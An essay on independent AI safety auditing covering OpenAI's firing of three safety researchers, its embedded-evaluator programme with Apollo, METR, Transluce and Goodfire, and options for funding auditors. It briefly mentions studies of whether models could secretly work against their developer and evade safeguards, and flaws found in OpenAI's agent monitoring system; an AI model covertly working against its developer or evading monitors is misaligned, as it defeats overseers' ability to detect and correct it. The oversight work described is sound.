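### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need help from a company's staff, who know which questions to ask. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

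OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking secret model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with an investigation. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt.

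OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied firing them for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

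The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes him as writing, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

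All three had also argued inside OpenAI against new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Korbak believes this is why he lost his job.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company must be able to fire people who leak its secrets, and the researchers may also have raised concerns that OpenAI found inconvenient. Either way, Korbak and Balesni say that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators. A staff member who doesn't know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid them all. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors, which would protect their secrets and their staff.

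### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedding. For three weeks in July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

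On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced a larger programme with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
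- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which are better than those of the summer pilot. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

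Information from employees is more tightly controlled. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion. That rule could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from.

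Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

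Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy the White House Accord but doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He praises the choice of evaluators, though he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence. But possible takeovers are another reason to question whether an evaluator will stay independent.

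### Who could dismiss the auditor

Anthropic wants pooled or government sources to fund evaluators in the long run. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool their money. How much either arrangement would help depends on who could dismiss an auditor for being too rigorous.

| Who pays | Who could dismiss the auditor | Main weakness |
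|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The auditor loses work by being strict |
| Donors | The donors, or the developer by ending access | Donations are unpredictable |
| All developers, through a levy | The fund's board | Developers could control the board or stop paying |
| An insurer | The insurer, or the developer by changing insurers | Insurers limit how much they will pay for a disaster |
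| The state | The officials in charge, or a legislature that cuts the budget | Officials may want to protect or punish a company |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay a levy of 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, regularly move them to a different company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

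This resembles Gujarat's common pool. Anthropic rents much of its computing, which doesn't count as capital spending, so the levy should cover rented computing too. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $30 billion a year with Google and Amazon, so a 0.05% levy on that would raise $15 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to start the fund. Companies could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a harsh report, so a legislature would need to make the levy compulsory.

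An insurer that has to pay for an accident wants its inspectors to find faults. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, after electrical equipment had burned down buildings. But for frontier AI, insurers first need someone they trust to assess the risk (Fortune, 2026), so they can't easily create the first auditors themselves. Their financial interest in preventing losses also stops at the limit of their policies. An insurer that will pay at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one.

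Government auditors don't depend on the developer for income, and a law can give them access that the developer can't withdraw. But officials could remove an auditor for being too hard on a company they favoured, or too easy on one they wanted to punish, as some wanted to punish Anthropic in February. A legislature could make such removals harder by appointing auditors for fixed terms, requiring published reasons for any dismissal and letting auditors challenge dismissals in court. The same protections would suit the board of a compulsory fund, whose members would otherwise depend on whoever appointed them.
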